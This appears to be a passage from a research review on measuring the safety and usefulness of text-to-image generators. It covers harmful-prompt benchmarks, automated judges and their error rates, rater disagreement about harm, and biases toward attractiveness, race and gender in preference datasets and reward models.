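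There is also weak evidence that choosing prompts by the images Stable Diffusion produced from them might make other generators look safer than they are. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran I2P on 11 models and found that 31% to 55% of images were inappropriate. Two models with different architectures, DeepFloyd IF and Paella, scored 38% and 55%, no better than Stable Diffusion. Stricter selection is more of a problem. According to *InGuard* (2026), a set called Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four of five pictures made from it are unsafe. A tuned model can improve a lot on such prompts but can hardly get worse.

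*InGuard* also points out that these prompt sets measure how often harm appears but not how severe it is. A generator that began depicting nosebleeds instead of mutilated bodies could keep the same unsafe rate.

Broader suites cover more kinds of harm. HEIM, or Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models, uses I2P for its toxicity score and also tests fairness, as Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *T2ISafety*, describe it. Their own suite has 12 tasks under the headings of toxicity, fairness and privacy. They collected about 70,000 prompts and use 2,669 of them for testing: 1,787 for toxicity, 646 for privacy and 236 for fairness. The fairness score compares the groups in a set of pictures with an even split. If P is the observed distribution over n groups and H(P) its entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread, the score is

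(log n − H(P)) / log n,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if only one group appears. The generators that drew 3,000 women out of 3,000 nurses would score 1. One that matched the American workforce, with 87% women, would still score 0.44, so this measure has a position on the question of which target is fair.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) has about 6,400 prompts in 14 categories, each with a written explanation of why it is risky. The paper criticises earlier sets for using automated text moderation to label prompts, with no human check. For *FVH-Bench* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues wrote 669 requests for pictures that need not look shocking but are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake login screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures.

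Unsafe rates from different test suites are not comparable. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an unsafe rate of 38% on I2P, which uses two automated judges in combination, and 47% on the toxicity prompts of T2ISafety, which uses a single, different judge.

### Automated judges and what they count

A study may produce tens of thousands of pictures, so software usually decides which are unsafe. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two programs, NudeNet or Q16, flagged it. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, but the researchers counted only exposed genitals, so it did not flag pictures that were merely provocative. Q16 looks for inappropriate content of any kind. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult or threaten people, or "otherwise cause anxiety".

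Q16 and the Stable Diffusion safety checker both build on CLIP, a network that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The safety checker comes with Stable Diffusion and withholds pictures it classifies as not safe for work. Researchers also use it to evaluate pictures, but then it has to score them without blocking any, or the worst ones won't be counted.

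Newer judges are language models that can process pictures. LlavaGuard, which some of Friedrich's co-authors developed, sorts unsafe pictures into nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies. Google's ShieldGemma 2 estimates the probability that a picture is harmful under each of several policies, and the researcher chooses the cut-off. Meta's LlamaGuard-3 Vision checks pictures against its own list of harms.

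Friedrich and colleagues gave the same pictures to four judges. In the table below, the first two columns of figures show unsafe rates for generators trained on cleaned data and on the original data. The last column shows the share of the original training pictures that each judge flagged.

| Judge | Generator trained on cleaned data | Generator trained on original data | Training pictures flagged |
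|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% | 1.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3 Vision | 9.2% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 9.2% | 12.0% | 2.4% |

The judges differ by a factor of two on how many pictures are unsafe, but all four agree that the original data made the generator worse. *TIDIER* (2026) reports a similar result for five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of them with added safety measures. Three further judges each ranked the versions in the same order as the first judge or swapped one adjacent pair (correlations of at least 0.90). The direction of a change is therefore more reliable than the measured rate of unsafe pictures, at least when the change is large.

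When changes are small, the choice of measure can determine whether a generator appears more or less safe. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) retrained a safety-tuned generator on harmless Pokémon pictures. In one set-up, the share of its outputs that were not safe for work fell from 9.20% to 8.92%, while the share with nudity rose from 1.80% to 2.28%.

The last column of the table is more worrying. LlamaGuard-3 flagged by far the largest share of the training pictures, which came from other image generators, but one of the two smallest shares of the new generators' output. It flagged only 3.4% of real web photographs. These collections differ in content as well as style, so style may not be the cause. But Brack and colleagues warn that nobody knows how much a picture's quality and style affect Q16 and NudeNet. Preference tuning changes both quality and style,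 so a classifier could make different mistakes before and after it.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the result

Let p be the true share of unsafe pictures, S the share of unsafe pictures that the judge catches and F the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags. The reported unsafe rate is

S × p + F × (1 − p).

Suppose 1% of pictures are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 pictures, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495. The reported unsafe rate is 5.9%, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged pictures are unsafe.

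In this table of invented cases, the judge always catches 90% of unsafe pictures (S = 0.9). If F, the share of safe pictures it wrongly flags, is also the same for both models, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by S − F, here 0.85. The reported change is then in the right direction but looks small next to the false alarms. If F differs between the models, even the direction can be wrong.

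| Case | True unsafe rate | Safe pictures wrongly flagged | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Tuning halves the harm | 0.5% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Tuning leaves harm unchanged, with fewer false alarms | 1% | 3% | 3.9% |
| Tuning doubles the harm, with slightly fewer false alarms | 2% | 4% | 5.7% |

In the second row, actual harm falls by half, but the reported rate barely changes. In the third, the reported rate falls by a third even though the generator is no safer, perhaps because its pictures are now brighter and tidier. In the last row, actual harm doubles, yet the reported rate falls.

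False alarms matter much less on harm-seeking prompts, where the same judge would flag 39% of the pictures if 40% were truly unsafe. They matter most on ordinary prompts, which are what most users write. Friedrich and colleagues say their own 1% unsafe rate on ordinary prompts is at the level of classifier noise, so the true rate could be close to zero.

The true rate of harmful pictures can be calculated as (reported rate − F) / (S − F), where S is the share of harmful pictures that the classifier flags and F is the share of harmless pictures that it flags by mistake. To estimate S and F, people must check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pictures, separately for the base model and the tuned one. Published error rates are a poor substitute. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of their combined classifier at about 9%, but they inferred this from the pictures still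 flagged under their strongest safety setting, most of which they assumed to be harmless.

Judges also do worse on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Li and colleagues compared several using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. A classifier called Multiheaded scored 0.94 on its own test set but 0.18 on a set of real photographs. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival judge, ImageGuard, which they trained on 68,000 hand-labelled pictures from T2ISafety. ImageGuard later had the same problem, catching only 20% of the harmful pictures in Zhu and colleagues' test.

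That test used 500 generated pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds, such as ordinary forms and diagrams. Dedicated safety judges caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.5% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6% and wrongly flagged 5.5%. By the formula, its reported unsafe rate would be about 5.5% for a generator that never produced this kind of harm and 5.6% for one that always did. LlavaGuard had no false alarms but caught only 1.6%. Neither judge was designed to detect forged documents, so these results are weak evidence of how well they detect nudity or gore. But a low unsafe rate can mean that the judge wasn't designed to detect the kind of harm in the pictures.

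Llama Guard 4 missed some harmful pictures because it lacked context. It caught 15% of them when it saw only the picture and 43% when it also saw the prompt. Zhu and colleagues caught 91% by asking GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, a series of specific questions about what each picture could be used for. This method flagged none of the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber harmful pictures if only 1% of pictures were harmful.

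### Measuring usefulness

Two automated scores dominate claims that a safety method leaves a generator as useful as before. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. The program then calculates the average μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together, for the generated pictures (g) and the real ones (r). The distance is

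‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^{1/2} ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how closely each picture matches its prompt, and higher is better.

FID rewards resemblance to the reference photographs, which usually come from the MS-COCO collection of everyday scenes. Tuning that makes pictures look like magazine covers may worsen FID even if everyone prefers them. The safety method in *Safe Latent Diffusion* worsened FID from 14.4 to as much as 18.8, but users rated its pictures as good as or better than the originals in about 63% of judgements. That 63% includes ties, so it doesn't support Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that users slightly preferred the safer pictures. If 30% of the judgements were ties, for example, 33% would have favoured the safer picture and 37% the original.

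CLIPScore gives a single number for how well an image matches its prompt overall, so a picture of two red vases can score well on a prompt for three blue ones. Question-based tests are designed to catch such errors. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering) checks each object, attribute, count and relation in the prompt with questions such as "How many vases are there?" A model that can interpret images answers them, and the score is the share of correct answers. GenEval makes similar checks.

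The choice of metric affects conclusions about safety methods. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that one safety method improved FID and barely changed CLIPScore but lowered the TIFA score by 6%. They have an interest in favoring TIFA, because their own method does well on it, but an image that leaves out a requested object is still less useful to the user. Of the 12 earlier safety methods they list, 11 reported FID and 11 reported CLIPScore, and they note a human study for only one. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) still tests Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, with FID and CLIPScore, although it adds some human evaluation.

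Question-based tests have weaknesses too. The model that answers the questions can miscount, and the score ignores whether the picture is ugly. A test also loses much of its value once a developer trains on it. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, for example, tuning on GenEval tasks without a KL penalty raised accuracy but lowered image quality. Scores that predict human preference, such as ImageReward, have a similar problem, because a generator tuned to score well on one preference model will probably score well on another that learned from similar choices.

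Measurements can easily miss a loss of variety. When Friedrich and colleagues cut the training set from 8 million pictures to 100,000, FID on their test prompts worsened only from 40.3 to 44.0, but a distance based on a different network, DINO, roughly doubled. They take the doubling as a sign of less varied content. Neither score directly measures whether ten requests for a nurse return ten different people. Researchers can check that by generating several pictures per prompt and comparing them with each other.

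The most direct test of whether users prefer a tuned model's pictures is still to have people compare them with another model's. They should see the two pictures in random order, without knowing which model made which, and the results should list wins, losses and ties separately. A study also has to report who the people were, which matters a great deal for judgements of harm.

### Whose judgement of harm?

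In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected a dataset called DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) to find out how much people disagree about harmful pictures. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain through the survey platform Prolific, in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups. The groups combined two genders, three age bands (18–27, 28–43, and 44 and over) and five ethnic categories (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). Everyone had agreed to see harmful content, spoke fluent English and had some education beyond school, so the sample is diverse but not representative of the public.

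The pictures in DIVE came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts that made image generators produce something harmful. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged each picture. Rastogi and colleagues chose 1,000 of them: 450 that might show bias, 300 that might be sexually explicit and 250 that might be violent. Within each type of harm and topic, they gave priority to pictures on which the earlier judgements were split. The submitter and all five policy raters agreed on "unsafe" for 44% of pictures in the original collection, but for only 5.5% in DIVE. DIVE therefore contains much more disagreement than one would expect for a generator's ordinary output.

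Each person rated about 50 pictures along with their prompts, and could read the prompt before deciding whether to reveal the picture. They rated how harmful they found the picture and how harmful they thought other people would find it, each on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful) with an "unsure" option. They also named the type of harm and could explain their answer. After the researchers removed careless raters, 31,980 responses remained, or about 32 per picture.

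People expected others to be more upset than they were themselves. Men's scores averaged 0.85 for harm to themselves and 1.24 for harm to others, and women's averaged 1.08 and 1.33. Black raters gave the highest average for harm to themselves, 1.20, and White raters the lowest, 0.77. Their averages for harm to others were closer, at 1.35 and 1.15. Age made almost no difference. So asking "Would people find this offensive?" will produce higher scores and smaller differences between groups than asking "Does this offend you?"

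These differences between groups are real but modest. For a similar picture, a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen White rater 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Individuals disagreed much more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, all raters together scored 0.24. Agreement was about the same within each gender, at 0.24 among men and 0.25 among women. The highest agreement of any group reported was only 0.33, among Black raters aged 18 to 27. A panel with the right mix of people would correct a bias in the average, but its members would still disagree with each other.

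Small panels can reach different verdicts depending on who is on them. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group of raters and five from raters outside it. Of the 450 bias pictures, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed.

The comparison with policy experts is less clear. By majority vote, the experts called 24% of the pictures unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 25% and LlavaGuard 34%, but often different pictures. All three agreed that 51% were safe and 9% were unsafe, and they split on the remaining 40%. In the bias category, all three agreed that 307 of the 450 pictures were safe, yet they missed much of the harm that the diverse raters saw, so judges can agree because they miss the same harms.

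Some of this gap comes from the method. For the diverse raters, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each person's two scores and then used the most common value, which makes a picture more likely to count as harmful. They also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so the gap could reflect training in the rules, different backgrounds or both.

Large panels are expensive, but language models do not easily replace them. A small Gemma model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.23 when the instructions told the model which demographic group to represent and explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. The first instructions had not explained the scale, so the improvement may have little to do with demographics.

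### What one unsafe rate can mean

If people disagree this much, the unsafe rate depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose ten people rate 100 pictures from a base model and 100 from its tuned version. Each base-model picture draws objections from three of the ten. All ten object to 20 of the tuned model's pictures, and nobody objects to the other 80.

| Rule for calling a picture unsafe | Base model | Tuned model |
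|---|---|---|
| Most raters object | 0% | 20% |
| Average share of raters who object | 30% | 20% |
| At least one rater objects | 100% | 20% |

Tuning made the generator less safe by the first rule and safer by the other two. An unsafe rate is therefore the share of pictures that a particular group of people, or a judge built on their labels, would call unsafe under a particular rule. It can still be used to compare a generator before and after tuning if the group and the rule stay the same and the study states them. The distribution of ratings is more informative, because it separates pictures that nearly everyone rejects from those that upset a minority. In DIVE, the policy raters and both judges agreed on "unsafe" for 17% of the explicit pictures but for less than 4% of the bias pictures, so a single rate is easier to interpret for nudity than for stereotypes.

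### Are sad and frightening pictures counted as harm?

Some critics object that safety labels treat pictures of grief or fear as if they showed violence or self-harm. The definitions give this objection some support. I2P's definition includes pictures that may "cause anxiety", and Brack and colleagues present disturbing facial expressions as an example of inappropriate output. T2ISafety counts "disturbing" content as a form of toxicity, but keeps it separate from violence. LlavaGuard has a category for disasters and emergencies, and DIVE's violent pictures include accidents and natural disasters, with prompts such as "people being taken by a tornado".

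The way researchers report I2P results adds to the confusion, because the seven categories describe the prompts, while Q16 only classifies pictures as inappropriate or not. When Schramowski and colleagues report 40% for self-harm, the classifiers flagged 40% of the pictures made from self-harm prompts, for any reason. A picture of someone weeping, made from one of those prompts, would count towards the 40% if Q16 flagged it, even if nobody in the picture was hurt.

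It is harder to say how often this happens. The estimated false-alarm rate of 9% is not enough to tell, because the safety setting used for that estimate also suppressed "suffering" and would have removed many of the sad pictures in question before the judges saw them.

LlavaGuard's category labels allow a better check. One in ten of Friedrich and colleagues' prompts came from the self-harm category, and many of these presumably led to gloomy pictures. Yet LlavaGuard labelled only 0.23% of all pictures from the generator trained on cleaned data as self-harm, so it is very unlikely to have counted every unhappy face as self-harm. It labelled 1.4% of all pictures as disasters or emergencies, about one in twelve of those it labelled unsafe. Some of these may have been no worse than a news photograph of a flood.

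The objection therefore holds for the broad definitions and for Q16's single verdict, but looks weak for LlavaGuard's self-harm label. None of these studies tested it directly by giving the judges pictures of mourning, storms and haunted houses in which nobody is injured, and counting how many they flag. Without such a test, a fall in Q16 scores after preference tuning could mean that the generator shows less violence, or only that it makes more cheerful pictures.

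## What annotators prefer and what reward models learn from them

A reward model learns to give harmful images lower scores only if harm affected the annotators' choices in its training data. Much research on general-preference tuning uses a few public datasets of such choices, or reward models trained on them. These datasets differ in who the annotators were, what they were asked and what material was removed.

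### Who chose, and what they were asked

The Pick-a-Pic dataset records the choices people made while using an image generator for their own purposes. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) collected it through a web application they advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user types a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. The version used in their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. A later version has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

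Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts that contained phrases from a list, banned users who generated explicit content and left those users out of the dataset. They acknowledge that some explicit prompts and pictures remained. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Labels on the remaining explicit pictures may also favour the more harmful picture, because users judge pictures made from their own prompts. Someone who got around the filter to make a nude will presumably pick the more explicit of two pictures.

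ImageRewardDB is the only one of these datasets whose annotators rated harmlessness. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion users, and recruited annotators through a data company. For each prompt, the annotators rated four to nine pictures for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them from best to worst. The annotation took two months and produced 136,892 comparison pairs from 8,878 prompts. However, the reward model learns only from the rankings. A low harmlessness rating therefore affects the model's scores only if the annotator also ranked the picture lower, and the ranking depended on fit and fidelity as well as harmlessness.

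Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) paid 50 annotators and 7 checkers, only seven of them aged 35 or over, to build the Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPDv2), described in *Human Preference Score v2*. The annotators ranked pictures from nine generators, along with some real photographs. The dataset holds 798,090 choices among 433,760 pictures. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as a number of pairs, but the paper's group sizes add up to that many pictures.) The average HPDv2 annotator supplied nearly 13,000 of the training comparisons, while Pick-a-Pic's users supplied about 133 choices each, so one annotator's taste has far more influence on HPDv2.

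The HPDv2 guidance asked annotators to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". It listed fit to the prompt and image quality as things to consider, but did not include harm among them. Abdel Magid and colleagues summarize the guidance as putting quality ahead of fit.

Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove style words, such as artists' names, from the prompts taken from DiffusionDB. They dropped prompts that a text classifier scored as too likely to be unsafe, and ran the rest through DALL·E 2's stricter safety checker. This filtering spares annotators from seeing gory or explicit pictures, but it also leaves the reward model with few examples of people rejecting them. The model's scores for such pictures are therefore largely extrapolated from harmless ones and from whatever the underlying network had already learned.

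*HPSv3* (2025) introduces HPDv3, a dataset that adds pictures from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and the choices of Midjourney users on Discord. It also adds 57,759 real photographs that an earlier automatic aesthetics predictor ranked in the top 10% of their categories. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and training used only pairs on which confidence in the winner exceeded 95%.

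Discarding disputed pairs makes the training labels more reliable, but it could remove evidence about harm. People often disagree about harm, as the DIVE ratings showed. If two thirds of annotators like a picture for its light and one third find it degrading, the pair would probably be discarded, and the objection would be missing from the reward model's training data.

| Dataset | Who judged | Criteria | Size | Material removed |
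|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web application | Personal preference | 583,747 examples, later 851,293 pairs | Prompts with listed phrases, banned users |
| ImageRewardDB | Trained annotators | Fit, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking | 136,892 pairs | Invalid annotations, which went back for relabelling |
| HPDv2 | 50 paid annotators and 7 checkers | Aesthetic appeal, fit and quality | 798,090 choices | Prompts that failed a safety filter |
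| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Aesthetic appeal, fit and quality | 1.17 million training pairs | Pairs with a disputed winner |

### How the choices become scores

PickScore, the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPS v2, the one trained on HPDv2, both start from CLIP. If E_text(c) and E_image(x) are CLIP's lists of numbers for the prompt c and the picture x, the score is

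s(x, c) = E_text(c) · E_image(x) / τ,

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and τ is a scale that the network learns. Training fits these scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry model. ImageReward learns in the same way but starts from BLIP, another network trained on pictures and text. In the ImageReward team's own comparison, BLIP predicted 65.1% of choices correctly and CLIP 63.0%.

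These reward models predict people's image preferences about as well as other people do. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, where random guessing would score 56.8% because of how the measure counts ties. People who had not written the prompts, drawn from Kirstain and colleagues' friends and coworkers, scored 68.0%. On HPDv2's test images, HPS v2 matched annotators' choices 83.3% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1% of pairs.

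The scores are also useful for selecting better pictures. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts and used PickScore to select the best one for each prompt. People preferred the selected picture to an ordinary picture from the same generator 71.4% of the time. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favored a more attractive picture over one more faithful to the prompt.

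### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people mistake an attractive face for a good picture. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept the data from 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, believing that a computer had generated them all. Half were actually photographs of real people from the CelebA-HQ collection. Some participants were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

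The main analysis compares the two real photographs in each set, since neither contains generation errors. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they judged aesthetics (p = 0.028). Faces that seemed more trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity made no detectable difference.

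Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, but p-values do not measure the effect's size. Mannering and colleagues also point out that participants rated each face's attractiveness after ranking it, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated what this bias could do to a leaderboard. Public leaderboards such as LMArena show users two pictures from different generators and turn their choices into Elo ratings. In 10,000 simulated runs using the participants' choices, generated faces that were more attractive than the real photographs (average attractiveness 67.9 versus 34.1) finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 versus 53.7), they led by only 12 points.

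Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics reduced the lead only slightly, from 131 points to 117. The 124-point lead combines the two. The simulation uses match-ups chosen for their difference in attractiveness, so it shows that a leaderboard could reward attractive faces over realistic ones, but not how much any real leaderboard does.

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ photographs with software that strengthens or weakens one facial attribute at a time. They made four edits of each photograph for each of 40 attributes, and every model scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely the score followed the strength of the "attractive" edit. MPS is a reward model trained on several dimensions of preference. For the last two models, the paper lists only the five strongest attributes, and "attractive"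 is not among them.

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 0.31 or weaker | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | 0.27 or weaker | Heavy make-up (−0.33) |

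The editing software may also have made the attractive faces look better in other ways, but the link between attractiveness and score also appeared in unedited photographs. HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 both in CelebA-HQ and in a second collection, where people had rated facial beauty. Among CelebA-HQ's 40 attributes, "attractive" was the best predictor of the score.

ImageReward, whose annotators rated harmlessness, shows less of this bias than the other preference models. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, the correlation between ImageReward's scores and attractiveness disappeared, while the other models' correlations generally weakened. The harmlessness ratings may not be the reason. Mannering and colleagues point to the instructions as a whole, which put less weight on personal taste than those of the other datasets. ImageReward's annotators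 also rated every picture on separate criteria before ranking it, which may have slowed them down. Another possible factor is that the model starts from BLIP. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

The link between reward and attractiveness is weaker in ordinary generated pictures. Mannering and colleagues made 50,000 faces with five generators and scored them with the four most affected reward models. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Strong tuning could still turn a weak correlation into a visible change. If reward r and attractiveness A follow a joint normal distribution, the theoretical optimum p* raises average reward by Var(r)/β and average attractiveness by Cov(r, A)/β. Measured in standard deviations, attractiveness therefore rises by the correlation times the rise in reward. With a correlation of 0.25, tuning that raises reward by two standard deviations raises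 attractiveness by half a standard deviation.

The tuning experiments went in the predicted direction. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, and a simpler face generator on PickScore, by following the gradient of the reward. Over three rounds of training, a separate classifier's estimate of the faces' average attractiveness trended upwards for both generators. The faces also became younger and more feminine, and the PickScore-tuned generator often turned non-White faces into White ones. The classifier agrees with human labels of attractiveness only 81% of the time, but it was trained on ratings of real photographs rather than on any preference dataset, so its errors should be largely independent of the reward models' errors.

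The proposed remedies start with data collection: ask about fidelity instead of taste, have annotators rate several criteria separately, and study whether time limits matter. (Slower participants showed less bias, though not significantly so.) For existing reward models, Mannering and colleagues propose a corrected score

Ŝ = S + aA + b,

where S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness. They choose a and b to minimise

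‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the attractiveness of a face reveals about its score. The first term keeps the corrected score close to the original, and λ sets how much that matters compared with removing the link. After fitting on 1,000 pictures from each generator and testing on the other 9,000, no correlation was larger than 0.11.

This correction needs an estimate of attractiveness for every face, so it reproduces the prejudices of the people whose ratings were used to make that estimate. It would also have to be switched off when a prompt asks for a beautiful face. A lower correlation in the scores is only indirect evidence about what a generator tuned on them would produce.

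### Matched pictures of different people

Attractiveness is not the only personal trait that affects the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues gave reward models sets of pictures designed to differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. The pictures came from three collections: CausalFace, which contains faces, and SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, which place people in occupations and surroundings. For each reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted the regression

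score ≈ b_0 + b_1 × race + b_2 × gender + b_3 × (race × gender).

b_1 and b_2 measure how much the score changes with race and gender, and b_3 measures any extra effect of a particular combination of the two. If the score measured only quality and the pictures were perfectly matched, all three would be close to zero.

The reward models did not score men's and women's faces equally, and the differences were largest for prompts that named an occupation. On average across the models, occupations accounted for about 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gender gaps. Men's faces tended to score higher as matches for occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, and women's faces for those that employ mostly women. But men's faces also scored higher in many occupations with a female majority, while women's faces did not score higher in occupations with a male majority.

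Where the scores follow the makeup of the workforce in this way, tuning on them would strengthen the stereotype. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or workplace helps show the occupation. A score that depends on the face when there are no other clues may therefore be less biased on complete scenes.

To compare races, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the pictures in each matched set by score. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the ranking does not simply reflect an association between White people and good qualities. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, instead ranked White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

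Another study suggests the opposite about race. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, used the generator FLUX to make pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or fishing. They scored the pictures against prompts that described the subject only as "a person", then converted the scores into shares of 100%, so an even split would give each group 14.3%. Pictures of White people got about 10% from HPSv2.0, the lowest share of any group, and about 12% from HPSv2.1.

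Abdel Magid and colleagues compared more closely matched pictures, so their result is better evidence about how HPS scores faces. Cai and colleagues' pictures are more like what users request, but FLUX made them separately for each group, so differences in background or quality could have affected the scores. Together, the two results suggest that HPS has no single racial preference across all kinds of pictures.

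The same study found that two versions of one reward model differ in which gender they score higher. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women on average, while HPSv2.1 scored men 0.10 lower and PickScore, a different model, scored them 0.12 lower. A result for one version of HPS may therefore not hold for the next.

### Following the reward uphill

The highest-scoring pictures matter most in tuning, but scoring existing pictures does not show what they would look like. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for them with a method called ReNO. It generates a picture from the starting static, scores it, calculates which small change to the static would raise the score, makes that change, and repeats. They used 100 repetitions and three fast generators that need only one step per picture.

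ReNO searches over the starting noise and leaves the generator's weights fixed, so it shows what a reward favours among the pictures a generator can already make, not what a generator tuned on that reward would produce. The search raises each picture's reward as far as it can, whereas a tuning run may stop early or include a penalty for departing from the base model. But tuning changes the pictures for every prompt and can produce some that the original generator could not have made from any starting noise.

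The first test used harmless prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", covering two genders, six racial groups and 35 activities. A classifier assigned each picture one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and Abdel Magid and colleagues flagged every picture above the lowest level. Following PickScore raised the flagged rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. The worst combination, PickScore with a version of the generator PixArt-α, raised the rate by 25 points.

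Because the count includes the mildest level above neutral, many of the newly flagged pictures may be only slightly suggestive. But the share of visible skin also rose, 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and the published examples include undressing, sexualised poses and nudity that none of the prompts asked for. These results are direct evidence against the idea that ratings of general appeal will steer ordinary requests away from sexual content, at least near the top of PickScore's range. They do not show whether PickScore gives sexualised pictures a higher score on average.

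Abdel Magid and colleagues also examined whether the search changes who appears in the picture. They first looked for static that made the generator draw, for instance, a Black woman when the prompt said only "photo of a doctor". They then ran the search from that static, using each reward in turn to guide it. Software classified the race and gender of the resulting face by comparing it with photographs of people who had reported their own. With HPS, 89% of the images that began with a non-White subject ended with one classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. With both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of images that began with a Black subject ended with one classified as White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of those that began with a woman ended with a subject classified as a man.

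Some of this could be the generator returning to its defaults. The static had been specially prepared to produce an unusual result for the prompt, so almost any disturbance might bring back the usual White doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues checked this by reversing the search so that it lowered the reward. Non-White subjects then mostly stayed non-White, and searches using HPS and ImageReward produced more faces classified as Black. The reward must therefore account for at least part of the change. However, the classifier relies on CLIP and could mistake a change of lighting or style for a change of race.

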